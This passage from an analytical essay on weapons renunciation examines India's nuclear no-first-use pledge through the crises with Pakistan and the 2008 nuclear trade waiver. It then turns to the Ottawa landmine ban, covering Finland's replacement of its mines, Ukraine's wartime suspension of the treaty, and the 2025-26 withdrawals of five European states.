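The Indians who drew lessons from the standoff did not blame the pledge either. The army blamed its slow mobilisation, which had given Pakistan time to prepare and foreign governments time to intervene, so it developed Cold Start. According to Clary and Narang, Musharraf's boast in December convinced the government to publish its nuclear doctrine, with the threat of massive retaliation. When a member of parliament asked whether the government had reviewed no-first-use because of Musharraf's threats, a minister pointed to the new doctrine, which kept the pledge (Rajya Sabha, *Review of nuclear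 defence policy*, 2003).

In 2008 gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai, and India did not strike back. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh feared that any attack strong enough to deter the Pakistani army might also provoke a nuclear response. The option of using nuclear weapons first would have freed him to retaliate only if India could have destroyed nearly all of Pakistan's nuclear weapons before Pakistan used them, which it could not do in 2008.

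### The strikes of 2016 and 2019

India ended its military restraint in September 2016, when its special forces raided targets across the Line of Control after militants killed 19 soldiers at an army base in Uri. In February 2019, a suicide bomber killed 40 paramilitary police at Pulwama, and India bombed a suspected militant camp at Balakot, in Pakistan proper rather than the disputed territory. Pakistan responded with air strikes the next day, and in the dogfight that followed India lost an aircraft and Pakistan captured its pilot, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review 127* (2019). Pakistan soon returned the pilot and the crisis ended.

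India responded far more forcefully in 2019 than after the 2008 Mumbai attacks, even though its pledge was the same and Pakistan had more nuclear weapons, including the short-range Nasr missile. The pledge therefore can't have been what held India back in 2008. The main change was that Narendra Modi's government was more willing to take risks and had guessed, correctly, that Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons over a limited strike.

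India's conventional strikes did not stop the militants. In Open's interview *The political resolve was to do something big*, the former chief of defence staff Anil Chauhan presented the strikes as a series of deterrent messages, but another major attack followed each one. Conventional retaliation deters terrorism poorly, and nuclear first use is no better, so India lost little by renouncing it.

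### The May 2025 conflict

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the two countries' treaty on sharing the Indus river system. Four days after the attack a Pakistani minister, Hanif Abbasi, threatened India with all of Pakistan's nuclear warheads if it cut off the water, according to CLAWS, an Indian military think tank. On 7 May India attacked what its government's press office described as nine major militant camps (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Pakistan fought back, and India then struck Pakistani air bases. The fighting ended on 10 May, after American diplomacy.

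This was the most serious fighting between the two countries in decades. Kristensen and Korda write that India's conventional strikes hit air and missile bases they believe have nuclear missions, though both governments took deliberate steps to avoid nuclear escalation. Early on 10 May, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place.

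Several things limited India's military campaign. India lost fighter jets on the first night, the United States wanted the fighting to stop, and India had said from the beginning that it was punishing terrorism, not trying to conquer territory. Further attacks on Pakistani bases would also have looked increasingly like an attempt to destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces. The option to use nuclear weapons first would have made that last problem worse and would not have eased the others.

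Pakistan had the option of using nuclear weapons first in 2025, but this did not stop India from bombing the camps or the air bases. An opinion article in ThePrint argues that Pakistan has never clearly defined when, where and how it would use nuclear weapons first, and that this vagueness gave India room to act. The threat of first use probably did discourage a large ground invasion, as in 2002. Pakistan is very unlikely to invade India on that scale, so India has much less use for the same threat.

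The pledge may even have helped India while it was bombing those bases. If Pakistan's commanders believed it, they had less reason to fear that the conventional strikes were the start of a nuclear attack. But Pakistan believes little of the pledge, which limits this benefit. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar argues similarly that other Indian and Pakistani restraints, such as their test moratoria, have gained time and created "pockets of predictability" without leading to negotiated agreements.

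The fighting also carried a serious risk of accident. The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* criticises Chauhan for attributing a strike on nuclear infrastructure at Kirana Hills to a weapon's unpredictable performance. Indian officers had denied at the time that they hit the site. If a stray missile did land there, Pakistan had only minutes to work out whether India had meant it. The no-first-use pledge could not have settled that question, because it covers only nuclear weapons.

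### Ministers' remarks and the search for other options

Indian officials have given Pakistan good reasons to doubt the pledge. In 2000 Vajpayee said Pakistan was mistaken if it thought India would wait for a bomb to fall. Shivshankar Menon, the national security adviser until 2014, wrote in a 2016 book that there was a "potential gray area" if an enemy's launch was certain and imminent. In November 2016 the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, said of no-first-use, "why should I bind myself?", though he added that he was speaking personally. The government did not formally rebuke him.

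In August 2019 a later defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that India's policy was still no-first-use but that what happens in future "depends on the circumstances". He was speaking at Pokhran, India's nuclear test site, and repeated the remark on social media. The analyst Panda notes that Singh, unlike Parrikar, was not speaking off the cuff, and that the remark confirmed long-standing doubts in Pakistan and China.

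Some retired officers want a formal change. Balraj Nagal, a former commander of India's nuclear forces, called for regular revision of the doctrine in *A regular review and appraisal of the nuclear doctrine*. He has argued for ambiguity in place of no-first-use, and asked how a democratic government could accept huge casualties when it knew an attack was coming. The question is fair, but a government rarely knows this, because Pakistan would move its missiles out of their bases to protect them as well as to fire them.

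Clary and Narang argue that these remarks fit a pattern in India's acquisitions. India had 30 to 40 warheads in 2003 and 130 to 140 in 2018. In the same period it acquired more accurate missiles, worked on missile defences, and improved the resolution of its best imaging satellites from 5.8 metres to 0.65 metres. It also made some weapons ready to launch within minutes. A state that only wanted to destroy cities in retaliation would not need all of this. They conclude that India is probably developing counterforce options, the ability to destroy Pakistan's long-range nuclear weapons before Pakistan can fire them.

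If India could destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons, it would no longer have to choose between killing millions of civilians and backing down after Pakistan used its short-range Nasr nuclear missiles. It could also fight any conventional war it chose. But a disarming strike works best before Pakistan has launched anything, which would explain why some officials want the option of striking first.

A more innocent explanation for some of the evidence is that India needs better missiles to deter China, and any missile that can reach Beijing can also be used against Pakistan. Clary and Narang accept this for the longest-range systems but think that others, such as very accurate short-range missiles, make sense mainly against Pakistan. A Stimson Center commentary on Narang's earlier warnings quotes the Indian general Krishnaswamy Sundarji, who dismissed disarming first strikes between small nuclear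 powers as "think-tank myths".

Sundarji seems right that such a strike would be a terrible gamble. Pakistan has at least 35 runways long enough for its nuclear-capable aircraft, as well as mobile missiles and underground storage sites, and it is developing sea-based weapons. If Pakistan had 80 long-range warheads, and India destroyed 90% of them and shot down half of the rest, four would still reach Indian cities. Clary and Narang themselves consider India's prospects dubious.

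India could withdraw the pledge in a day, but it still could not safely strike first because it lacks the ability to find Pakistan's weapons. The pledge has not stopped India from trying to acquire that ability, and Pakistan has to prepare for a first strike that India says it will never make. The resulting arms race should not be counted among the pledge's disadvantages for India, because it comes from Pakistan's doubt that India has renounced anything.

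### The debate since 2025

The Indian government has kept the pledge since the conflict and put more emphasis on conventional force. Chauhan reaffirmed no-first-use and massive retaliation in 2024 (News On AIR, *Uniqueness of India’s Nuclear Trajectory*, 2024). In July 2025 he said that nuclear weapons were for deterrence, not for fighting. He added that India would not be deterred by "nuclear blackmail" (Rising Kashmir, *India will not be deterred by nuclear blackmail*). He repeated both points at a military seminar in April 2026 (The Week, *No separate domain for India’s nukes, will be part of cognitive war*, 2026).

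Pakistani writers see the same policy as more threatening. Kazmi (2026), in *Denying Space for War in South Asia*, argues that India keeps looking for ways to fight limited wars below the nuclear threshold. A commentary in Pakistan's The News, *India's nuclear restraint is the real fiction*, calls the pledge unverifiable and increasingly hard to believe. In India, The Citizen's *The Nuclear Edge* asks whether Chauhan's confidence about fighting below the threshold might spread to nuclear war. Sood is more optimistic and thinks leaders on both sides have been more restrained in these crises than Western commentators recognise.

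India gives up less by making the pledge because its conventional options leave fewer situations in which it might want a nuclear threat. Those options also make India more likely to fight a war in which Pakistan is tempted to use nuclear weapons. That risk would be a drawback of the conventional strategy, and India would face it with or without the pledge.

Changes in India's nuclear forces are harder to interpret. Kristensen and Korda think that India, which has about 190 warheads to Pakistan's 170, may have begun to deploy a few of them on a submarine. India's World cautions that the figure of 12 deployed warheads is an outside estimate that India has not confirmed. Submarines are good for retaliation because they are hard to find, so the deployment is consistent with no-first-use. But warheads already on missiles give Pakistan less warning if India abandons the pledge.

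The pledge might disadvantage India more against China, whose conventional forces are stronger than India's. If India were losing a war in the Himalayas, a threat to use nuclear weapons first might help it, as such a threat helps Pakistan. So far India has relied on reinforcing its troops along the border. Sood points out that neither government has made nuclear threats since their relations deteriorated in 2020, which may be because both have no-first-use policies or because China is preoccupied with the United States. The disputed land is also remote, and a nuclear threat over it would be hard to believe.

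### The pledge and the 2008 nuclear trade waiver

Indian diplomats often cite no-first-use as proof that India is a responsible nuclear power. The largest reward for that reputation came in September 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from one of its trade rules. The group, whose members control most nuclear exports, bars nuclear trade with states that do not accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The waiver was valuable to India, which had never signed the NPT and was short of uranium for its power stations.

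India's no-first-use pledge played some part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 decision to grant India a waiver allowing nuclear trade. The group decides by consensus, and several members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, had been withholding their agreement. On 5 September the Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement reaffirming both India's moratorium on nuclear tests and its no-first-use pledge. The group approved the waiver the next day.

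The Nuclear Suppliers Group's decision to grant India a waiver listed the Indian commitments on which it was based, and no-first-use was not among them. They included opening civilian reactors to inspection, controlling exports and continuing the test moratorium. India had not promised no-first-use in its 2005 bargain with the United States either. The Bush administration pushed for the waiver mainly because it wanted India as a partner as China grew stronger, and because it hoped to sell reactors. It would probably have wanted both even if India had kept its nuclear policy ambiguous.

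Pakistan, which had not renounced first use, asked the United States for a civilian nuclear deal like India's and did not get one. The refusal is weak evidence that India's pledge helped it, because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The sanctions that the United States imposed on both countries after their 1998 nuclear tests are better evidence. It lifted most of them in September 2001, when it needed help in Afghanistan, and treated the two countries alike although only India had renounced first use.

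The pledge therefore played only a small part in winning India the waiver. Abandoning it in the summer of 2008 would still have been foolish, since a single determined government could have blocked the waiver. India would risk less by abandoning the pledge now, because the waiver does not depend on no-first-use, and a new nuclear test would endanger the waiver far more than a change of doctrine would.

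## Joining and leaving the landmine ban

India could withdraw its no-first-use pledge in a day, but a member of the Ottawa Convention that wants landmines again must give six months' notice and then make or buy new ones, because it has destroyed its old stock. Five European countries near Russia, which kept its own landmines, left the convention between December 2025 and February 2026. Some of them are already paying to replace the mines they gave up. The five countries' plans allow a rough estimate of part of what the renunciation cost.

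### What the convention bans

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive that goes off when a person steps on, touches or comes near it. Members of the Ottawa Treaty promise never to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer such mines, or to help anyone else do so. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) explains that members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear mined land, and that they can't attach reservations. They may keep a small number of mines to train people in clearance.

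Anti-vehicle mines, which normally need a vehicle's weight to set them off, remain legal, although another treaty restricts their use. Command-detonated weapons, which explode only when a soldier fires them, are also legal. The American Claymore, for example, throws hundreds of steel balls in one direction. A soldier in a member's army may fire one by wire from a trench but may not attach a tripwire to it, because then the victim would set it off. The convention therefore bans a type of trigger, and armies can do part of a mine's job with weapons that are triggered differently. The line isn't always clear. Tollefsen and Evans (2025), both of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warn in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* that some anti-vehicle mines have fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off.

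Earlier talks at the United Nations had required every government's agreement, and the heaviest users of mines refused. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. This process produced a strict treaty quickly, but Russia did not join, so its neighbours that did got no Russian promise to give up mines in return.

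### Why Russia's neighbours joined

Lithuania ratified the convention in 2003, Estonia joined in 2004 and Latvia in 2005. All three entered NATO and the European Union in 2004. Most of their new allies had already joined the convention, and NATO's promise to defend them gave them far more security than any minefield could. Each also had only a few thousand mines at most to give up, so the selection effect is strong for the Baltic states.

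Finland had much more to give up. It was outside NATO, shared a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, relied on reservists to defend it, and had about a million anti-personnel mines that its army wanted to keep. Its government decided in 2004 to join in 2012, which gave the army time to buy replacements. By then every other EU country had joined except Poland, which ratified later in 2012. Finland liked to present itself as a supporter of humanitarian law and found its absence awkward. Relations with Russia were also much better than they are now.

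Because its army still valued the mines, Finland is a better guide than the Baltic states to what a renunciation can cost.

### What mines do for a defender

A minefield is mainly an obstacle. It slows attackers, who have to stop to clear a path or find a way round. It also channels them, since a commander who believes one field is mined will send troops through the next, where the defender may have aimed artillery in advance. Attackers who find mines around them while under fire are pinned in place, because they can't safely advance or scatter. A wounded soldier also takes others out of the fight, because they have to carry the casualty to safety.

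An army can lay anti-personnel mines around anti-vehicle mines to keep a road blocked for longer. An engineer can usually walk up to an anti-vehicle mine and lift it by hand, but anti-personnel mines around it make this slow and dangerous.

Most of a minefield's military value depends on the defender watching it and firing on anyone who tries to cross. Australian forces in Vietnam laid an 11-kilometre barrier minefield that they did not have enough troops to guard, and the Viet Cong dug up many of the mines and reused them. According to Tollefsen and Evans, mines from this barrier killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250, roughly a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war.

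The need for covering fire also makes it hard to measure how useful mines are. Suppose drones and artillery hit an attacking group once every five minutes while it is in the open. The group takes two hits if it crosses in ten minutes, but twelve if mines lengthen the crossing to an hour. Someone counting casualties by weapon would credit all twelve to the drones and artillery, although ten of them happened only because the mines slowed the group down.

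### The Red Cross studies

The ICRC commissioned the best-known assessment of the military value of anti-personnel mines and published it in 1996. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer, used military histories and the experience of other officers to examine how armies had used the mines in 26 conflicts since 1940. He found no conflict in which they had played a major part in deciding the outcome. A group of military experts reviewed his conclusions in Geneva in February 1996 and endorsed them.

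It also found that armies rarely used the mines as their own manuals required. Soldiers are supposed to mark and map a minefield so that their own side can avoid it and later clear it. Even professional armies found this extremely difficult in battle, according to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines the false promise of security through exceptionalism in war* (2025). A second panel of senior officers reaffirmed the conclusions in 2004 and said that other weapons could now do the same jobs.

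The study has weaknesses. The ICRC commissioned this research into whether the mines were useful after concluding in 1994 that the world should prohibit them, so officers who disagreed had less reason to come to Geneva. The test was also very demanding, because few small weapons have decided a war by themselves, and an army would be unlikely to give up mortars for that reason. A commander wants to know whether mines would delay an attack by an hour or save a platoon, but military histories seldom record this, especially when the minefield contained both anti-personnel and anti-tank mines. The findings about marking, mapping and accidents are more convincing, because observers could see and count these things.

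The argument in the ICRC's reassessment of November 2025 relies more on new technology. Tollefsen and Evans argue that sensors and drones now let an army watch ground it once had to mine, and that precise weapons can block a route and then move elsewhere. Attackers can also clear mines faster, for example with line charges, ropes of explosive that blast a path through a minefield. Mines have hardly improved since the 1980s, and snow, floods and marsh make them unreliable. Some modern mines are supposed to destroy themselves after a set time, but the mechanism often fails, and then nobody knows which ones are still live.

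Much of this is persuasive, particularly the argument about self-destructing mines. The argument about snow is weaker for Finland, which plans to buy tripwire mines that soldiers can fix to trees as well as buried mines. Ukraine's 2023 offensive is a recent counterexample to the argument about clearing equipment, because it stalled in Russian minefields even though Ukraine had some Western breaching vehicles and line charges.

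Their evidence on cost is poor. They compare an American artillery shell full of anti-personnel mines, which would cost about $13,500 today, with a surveillance system that sells for around $2,000, while admitting that the two aren't directly comparable. The shell scatters 36 mines, so each costs about $375, and a simple hand-laid mine costs even less.

### Finland's replacements

Finland finished destroying its stockpile of anti-personnel mines in August 2015. It destroyed more than a million, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website, and in 2021 it still held 15,851 for training.

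To replace its anti-personnel mines, Finland bought improved anti-tank mines and directed charges, which work much like a Claymore. It also bought night-vision devices, drones, reconnaissance equipment and rocket launchers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (2026). Each item does part of what the mines did, but none can guard a forest path for months with nobody present. The directed charges kill infantry at close range, but a soldier has to be there to fire them. Drones and night-vision equipment help find attackers whom a mine would have stopped without anyone seeing them, and rockets can hit them from far away.

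Finnish engineers tried to develop a closer substitute for the original mine. The trade publication Army Technology reports that a Finnish-designed device that launches itself into the air proved controversial. The convention allows such a device only if a soldier, rather than the victim, sets it off.

When Finland planned its accession in 2004, officials put the cost of replacing the mines at roughly €200–300 million over several years. That figure probably overstates the cost of the renunciation, because the replacements included drones and night-vision equipment that any modern army would have bought eventually. Even so, Finland saved no money by giving up its mines, which had cost almost nothing to keep. They followed a 1960s design, and the army's inspector of engineers, Colonel Riku Mikkonen, says such mines can last more than fifty years in storage. In the five-part account, M was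 therefore negative for Finland, whereas the United States saved a little by giving up biological weapons.

The Finnish military says its replacements for mines have been vitally important and that new mines will complement them. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, said the war in Ukraine shows that drones have not replaced traditional weapons and that infantry still matters, according to Ukrinform's *Finland plans to produce anti-personnel mines*. Finland gained a much larger substitute when it joined NATO in 2023, but it still decided to leave the convention. This suggests that its military now values mines more than it did in 2012, or trusts the alternatives less.

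Finland fought no war while it was without its mines, so giving them up has caused it no military loss so far. A decade of peace is weak evidence that the mines were unnecessary.

### Mine warfare in Ukraine

Ukraine, which had also given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, is the only one of Russia's neighbours to have fought a full-scale war as a member of the convention. It had inherited more than six million Soviet anti-personnel mines, and when it ratified in 2005 it had until 2010 to destroy them. Destruction was slow and expensive, and when Russia invaded in February 2022 Ukraine still had about 3.3 million, in breach of the treaty. Most were small plastic mines that rockets or aircraft scatter. If Ukraine had met the deadline, it would have had only a few mines for training.

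In 2022 Ukraine retook more than 6,000 square kilometres from thinly spread Russian forces in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions. The Russian general Sergei Surovikin then ordered the building of more than 800 kilometres of layered defences, including trenches, obstacles and dense minefields. *Legality and Reality*, a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, says this line did much to weaken Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023. The minefields slowed and wore down Ukrainian units, and the fighting became a contest over fixed positions, which suited Russia.

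Those minefields are the best modern evidence that mines work, but they are weak evidence of what anti-personnel mines do on their own. Anti-vehicle mines, which the convention allows, stopped most of the armoured vehicles. Anti-personnel mines probably mattered a lot when Ukrainian engineers then tried to clear paths on foot. But Russia had also sent in many newly mobilised troops since the previous autumn, and its attack helicopters and drones hit vehicles that had stopped. ICDS discusses mines of all types together when it assesses their tactical value. The evidence against anti-personnel mines has the same problem. Tollefsen and Evans report that Russian and Norwegian military analyses of the first 1,000 days give no significant evidence of an advantage from anti-personnel mines, but add that such analyses rarely separate the two types. The lack of evidence for an advantage is therefore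 only a weak reason to think there wasn't one.

They also cite an estimate that drones cause about 80% of casualties among troops. The figure is good evidence that drones matter more than mines, but weaker evidence that drones have replaced them, because minefields help drones by holding attackers still. Drones may even have made anti-personnel mines more useful. Drones destroy so many vehicles that Russian soldiers increasingly attack on foot in small groups, and anti-vehicle mines don't stop people on foot. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, gave this change in tactics as his reason for supplying anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Drones can also lay mines, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that Russian forces have modified commercial quadcopters for mine warfare.

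There is no sign that Ukraine's membership in the landmine ban encouraged Russia to mine more. ICDS traces Russia's reliance on mines to Soviet doctrine and to the flat, open land on its western side, and says Russia has the world's largest stock. Russia would almost certainly have used mines whatever Ukraine had promised, so R in the five-part account is close to zero. Ukraine's foreign ministry complains of an "asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", but that complaint is about the value Ukraine lost by keeping its own promise.

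But Ukraine did not fully comply with the ban. Researchers for Landmine Monitor, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual report, found that Ukraine had also used anti-personnel mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). ICDS says Ukraine used fewer mines than Russia and placed them more carefully, on routes it expected Russian troops to take.

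Membership probably weakened Ukraine's defence somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much. Ukraine had destroyed about half of its inherited mines, and a government that has promised to give up a weapon has little reason to train soldiers to use it. Most of Ukraine's European suppliers were members and could not send any mines. The United States announced a transfer only after almost three years of war. But the treaty can't explain Ukraine's worst early loss of territory, in the south in February and March 2022. Russian columns drove out of Crimea by road, and Ukraine could legally have used anti-vehicle mines and blown up bridges to stop them. Later, it had millions of old anti-personnel mines, a supply of American ones and eventually a great many drones. If Ukraine had obeyed the convention fully and received no American mines, membership would have weakened its defence more.

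### Article 20 and the early exits

Article 20 of the convention lets a member withdraw, but it must notify the other members and the United Nations and fully explain its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months later. If the state is in an armed conflict at that point, it remains a member until the conflict ends. A state that gave notice in March and was invaded in July would therefore still be barred from laying mines in October if the war was continuing.

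The five countries gave notice of withdrawal while they were at peace. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving in March 2025, and Finland's government announced on 1 April that it also planned to leave.

| Country | Joined | Notice to the United Nations | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
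| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five withdrawing states blamed Russia for their decision. Estonia's notice cited "exceptional circumstances" and the war against Ukraine. In *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025), Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs cites the country's defence needs in a worse security environment and promises to keep supporting the convention's humanitarian aims. ICDS argues that the five wanted to leave while they still legally could, having seen that Ukraine could not.

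The wartime rule in Article 20 gives governments that fear war a strong reason to leave the convention early. Suppose a state sees a 10% chance of war in the next ten years and wants mines only if war comes. If it could leave on the day of an invasion, it would probably stay, and nine times out of ten it would never need to leave. Because Article 20 doesn't let it wait that long, it has to leave now if it values mines enough, and the convention loses a member that would most likely never have laid a mine.

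The rule is still defensible, because armies lay most of their mines during wars, and a ban that members could drop as soon as fighting began would prevent very little. The drafters accepted a higher risk of early departures in return for a ban that holds in wartime. For a member, though, the right to withdraw is a poor hedge, because withdrawal can't take effect during a war, which is when a government would want it.

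Article 20 also can't be the whole explanation. Finland had destroyed its mines and had no factory making them. Even if it could have left the treaty on the first day of a war, it would have had no mines to lay unless another country supplied them. Members may not stockpile or produce mines, so a state that wants a stock ready before a war has to leave the treaty years ahead, whatever the notice period.

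### Ukraine's claim to have suspended the treaty

Ukraine could not withdraw from the convention, so it decided to suspend it instead. Its foreign ministry defended the decision at the end of June 2025, and the United Nations circulated Ukraine's formal notice on 21 July. Suspension, which the convention does not provide for, means that a treaty stops applying for a time without the state leaving it.

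Ukraine argued that when it signed and ratified the landmine ban, the present circumstances did not exist and nobody could have foreseen them. General treaty law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the change concerns something essential to the state's original consent and radically alters what the state still has to do under the treaty.

ICDS finds Ukraine's claim that its obligations had lapsed hard to sustain, because the convention exists to restrain the use of mines in war. Its members promised "never under any circumstances" to use them, and they obviously had circumstances such as invasion in mind. Ukraine also weakened its claim by not making it until 2025, eleven years after Russia seized Crimea and began the war in eastern Ukraine.

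The other members rejected Ukraine's suspension of the treaty at their annual meeting in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend. The meeting's final document states that the treaty does not allow suspension and asks Ukraine to work within the convention (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Several governments also sent formal objections to the United Nations.

The legal case against Ukraine's suspension of the landmine ban is strong, but Ukraine has so far faced few consequences. Other members could in principle bring proceedings against it, but they would first have to show that any member may complain of a breach that has not harmed it directly. Countries that strongly support the ban, such as Canada and Norway, have continued to help Ukraine in the war. They still can't help it with anti-personnel mines, so the suspension gave Ukraine very little access to new foreign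 supplies of them.

### The time and money needed to make mines again

The best evidence on the cost of reversing a decision to join the ban comes from Finland. Its armed forces want to buy an initial one million anti-personnel mines for about €100 million, or about €100 each, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), a Finnish news report from October. Mikkonen says roughly half a dozen Finnish companies, including ordinary machining firms, could make them, and the government plans no subsidies to start production. The army has not yet signed any contracts.

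Finland hopes to start producing landmines in 2028. In January it was aiming for the first mines in 2027, according to Internazionale's *Finland to acquire anti-personnel landmines and start training staff* (2026), so the plan has already slipped. Finland gave notice of its withdrawal in July 2025, so it will have waited at least two and a half years for its first new mines, and longer for the full million. In 1969, American officers estimated that restarting biological weapons production would take two to three years. Landmines are far simpler weapons, and the Finnish army wants simple, easy-to-use models first.

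Part of the delay comes from the convention's success. Most of the countries that normally sell Finland weapons are still members, so they can't make or sell these mines. Only a few of its established suppliers, such as the United States, South Korea and Israel, have long been outside the treaty. When nearly every state gives up a weapon, the factories close, and a state that changes its mind has to start again almost alone. In the five-part account, T grows with the number of other states that renounce the weapon, even if the rival isn't one of them.

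The army also needs time to lay the mines, which Finland doesn't intend to put along the border in peacetime. Mikkonen would ideally like the government to decide six months before any fighting, according to a February 2026 AFP report carried by Space War. After a surprise attack, much of the stock would still be in storage.

The other countries have published less. Lithuania's deputy defence minister said the country would spend hundreds of millions of euros on anti-tank and anti-personnel mines combined, according to Eunews, but the report doesn't give the share for each. Poland and Finland plan to produce millions of anti-personnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Estonia and Latvia have been less definite about production.

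These prices weaken the argument that mines are a waste of money. If Finland's new mines last fifty years and the chance of war with Russia is 1% a year, Finland has a 40% chance of needing them. They would then have to prevent only about €250 million of damage in that war to justify their price. If clearing them afterwards cost another €500 each, the figure would rise to €750 million. Russia's war in Ukraine has done hundreds of billions of euros of damage, so even a weapon of quite limited military value could prevent enough damage to justify its cost. A good case for the ban therefore has to rest mainly on what mines do to civilians.

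### The humanitarian return

By 2026, 94 countries had destroyed all their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, according to Global Rift's account of the latest Landmine Monitor. Thirty-two members had cleared all their known minefields. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. In 2025 clearance teams destroyed about 115,000 anti-personnel mines and cleared 163 square kilometres, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

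Landmines and other explosives left over from wars killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to Landmine Monitor. That was up from 6,279 in 2024 (UN News, 2025) and about twice as many as in 2013. About 84% of the victims were civilians. Because the count includes explosives other than landmines, the convention could not have prevented all of these casualties even if every state had joined.

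Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the 2025 casualty total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New use clearly contributed, but the five European withdrawals can't have, because none took effect before 27 December 2025 and the countries had not yet made any new mines. Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the convention, had 3,493 of the recorded casualties, just over half. In Syria, many of the victims were people returning home after the fall of the Assad government.

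Nobody knows how many casualties the convention has prevented. If armies would otherwise have laid a tenth of the 55 million destroyed mines, and one in a hundred of those had injured someone, the figure would be 55,000. Different guesses could easily make it ten times higher or lower. The selection effect lowers it, because many governments destroyed mines they never expected to use.

Finland's million mines were in storage, so destroying them probably saved very few people directly. But Finland also strengthened a rule that other countries might follow, which mostly benefited civilians in poorer countries with recent wars. A national cost-benefit analysis would count little of this benefit, but Finland's government could reasonably have thought it worthwhile.

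The rule did influence some countries outside the treaty. Abramson notes that for many years the United States made no new anti-personnel mines and transferred none to other countries. He knows of only one American use in that period, an isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States was also the largest funder of mine clearance. But Russia, the country that mattered to its neighbours, did not reciprocate.

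The United States has since loosened its limits on antipersonnel mines. President Joe Biden restricted their use in 2022 but made an exception for Ukraine in November 2024. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 policy. His directive allows the United States to use mines anywhere in the world and lets regional commanders decide when to use the kinds that are supposed to destroy or disable themselves. The convention bans its members from using these kinds too.

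Stohl, of the Stimson Center in Washington, suggests that the American transfers to Ukraine helped cause the European withdrawals. The transfers may have made leaving easier to defend. When Finland's debate became public in late November 2024, a week after the American announcement, Estonia's prime minister said his country was "following the Finnish lead", according to GPS Daily's *Finland mulls reintroduction of banned anti-personnel mines*. But Lithuania's parliament had already voted in July 2024 to leave the similar treaty on cluster munitions, so the countries nearest Russia were reconsidering such bans before the United States sent any mines.

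### The case against leaving

Critics of withdrawal usually start with the mines' military value. Norwegian People's Aid's *Frequently asked questions* calls the security worries of the five countries understandable but says that anti-personnel mines have negligible value against an invading army. It relies on the ICRC's 1996 study, which supports the more modest claim that the mines have not decided wars. Stohl argues more carefully that leaving is highly unlikely to give a significant military advantage to the four countries that had announced it by then. She may be right about the size of the advantage, particularly for states with many drones and strong allies, but the mines cost only €100 each, so the advantage doesn't have to be large to justify buying them.

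The danger to civilians is a better objection. The five countries would lay the mines mainly on their own land, where their own people would have to live afterwards. Ukraine's national mine action platform reported in February 2026 that about 132,000 square kilometres might be contaminated with mines or other explosives. Mikkonen answers that Finland will know where its mines are and will clear them after a war. Finland has a well-organised army and plans to record its minefields with a smartphone app, so it should do better than most. But the 1996 study found that careful mapping tends to break down in battle, and an enemy that captures the ground may move the mines or add its own.

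Critics also fear that other states will follow. Toombs, in *Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, describes the treaty as a rare global consensus that is now under pressure. Five states have left so far, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined, leaving the treaty with 162 members. The greater risk may be that members come to read Article 20 as a warning to leave early. A member that fears a neighbour can see that five stable democracies did so, and that Ukraine, which did not, ended up in a legal dispute with friendly states.

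The withdrawals have done the five states little diplomatic harm. The United Nations human rights chief said he was gravely alarmed, and at least 80,000 people signed a petition against the withdrawals. The other members expressed only "regret" in their joint document. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Canada regretted the withdrawals but blamed Russia for them.

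Supporters of leaving expect a benefit even before the mines arrive. ICDS argues that the public announcements help deter Russia because its planners have to allow for minefields in the Baltic Defence Line, a belt of fortifications up to 50 kilometres deep. The effect is probably small while there are no mines to lay. Russia knows the Finnish production schedule, and until 2028 it has more reason to worry about the anti-tank mines and drones that these countries could always have used.

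Leaving has also complicated defence planning with allies. Canada leads NATO's multinational force in Latvia, Germany leads the one in Lithuania and Britain leads the one in Estonia. Canada, Germany and Britain are still members of the convention, so their soldiers may not lay anti-personnel mines or help the host army lay them, although they may have to fight in areas it has mined.

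## Nuclear disarmament in South Africa, Ukraine and Libya

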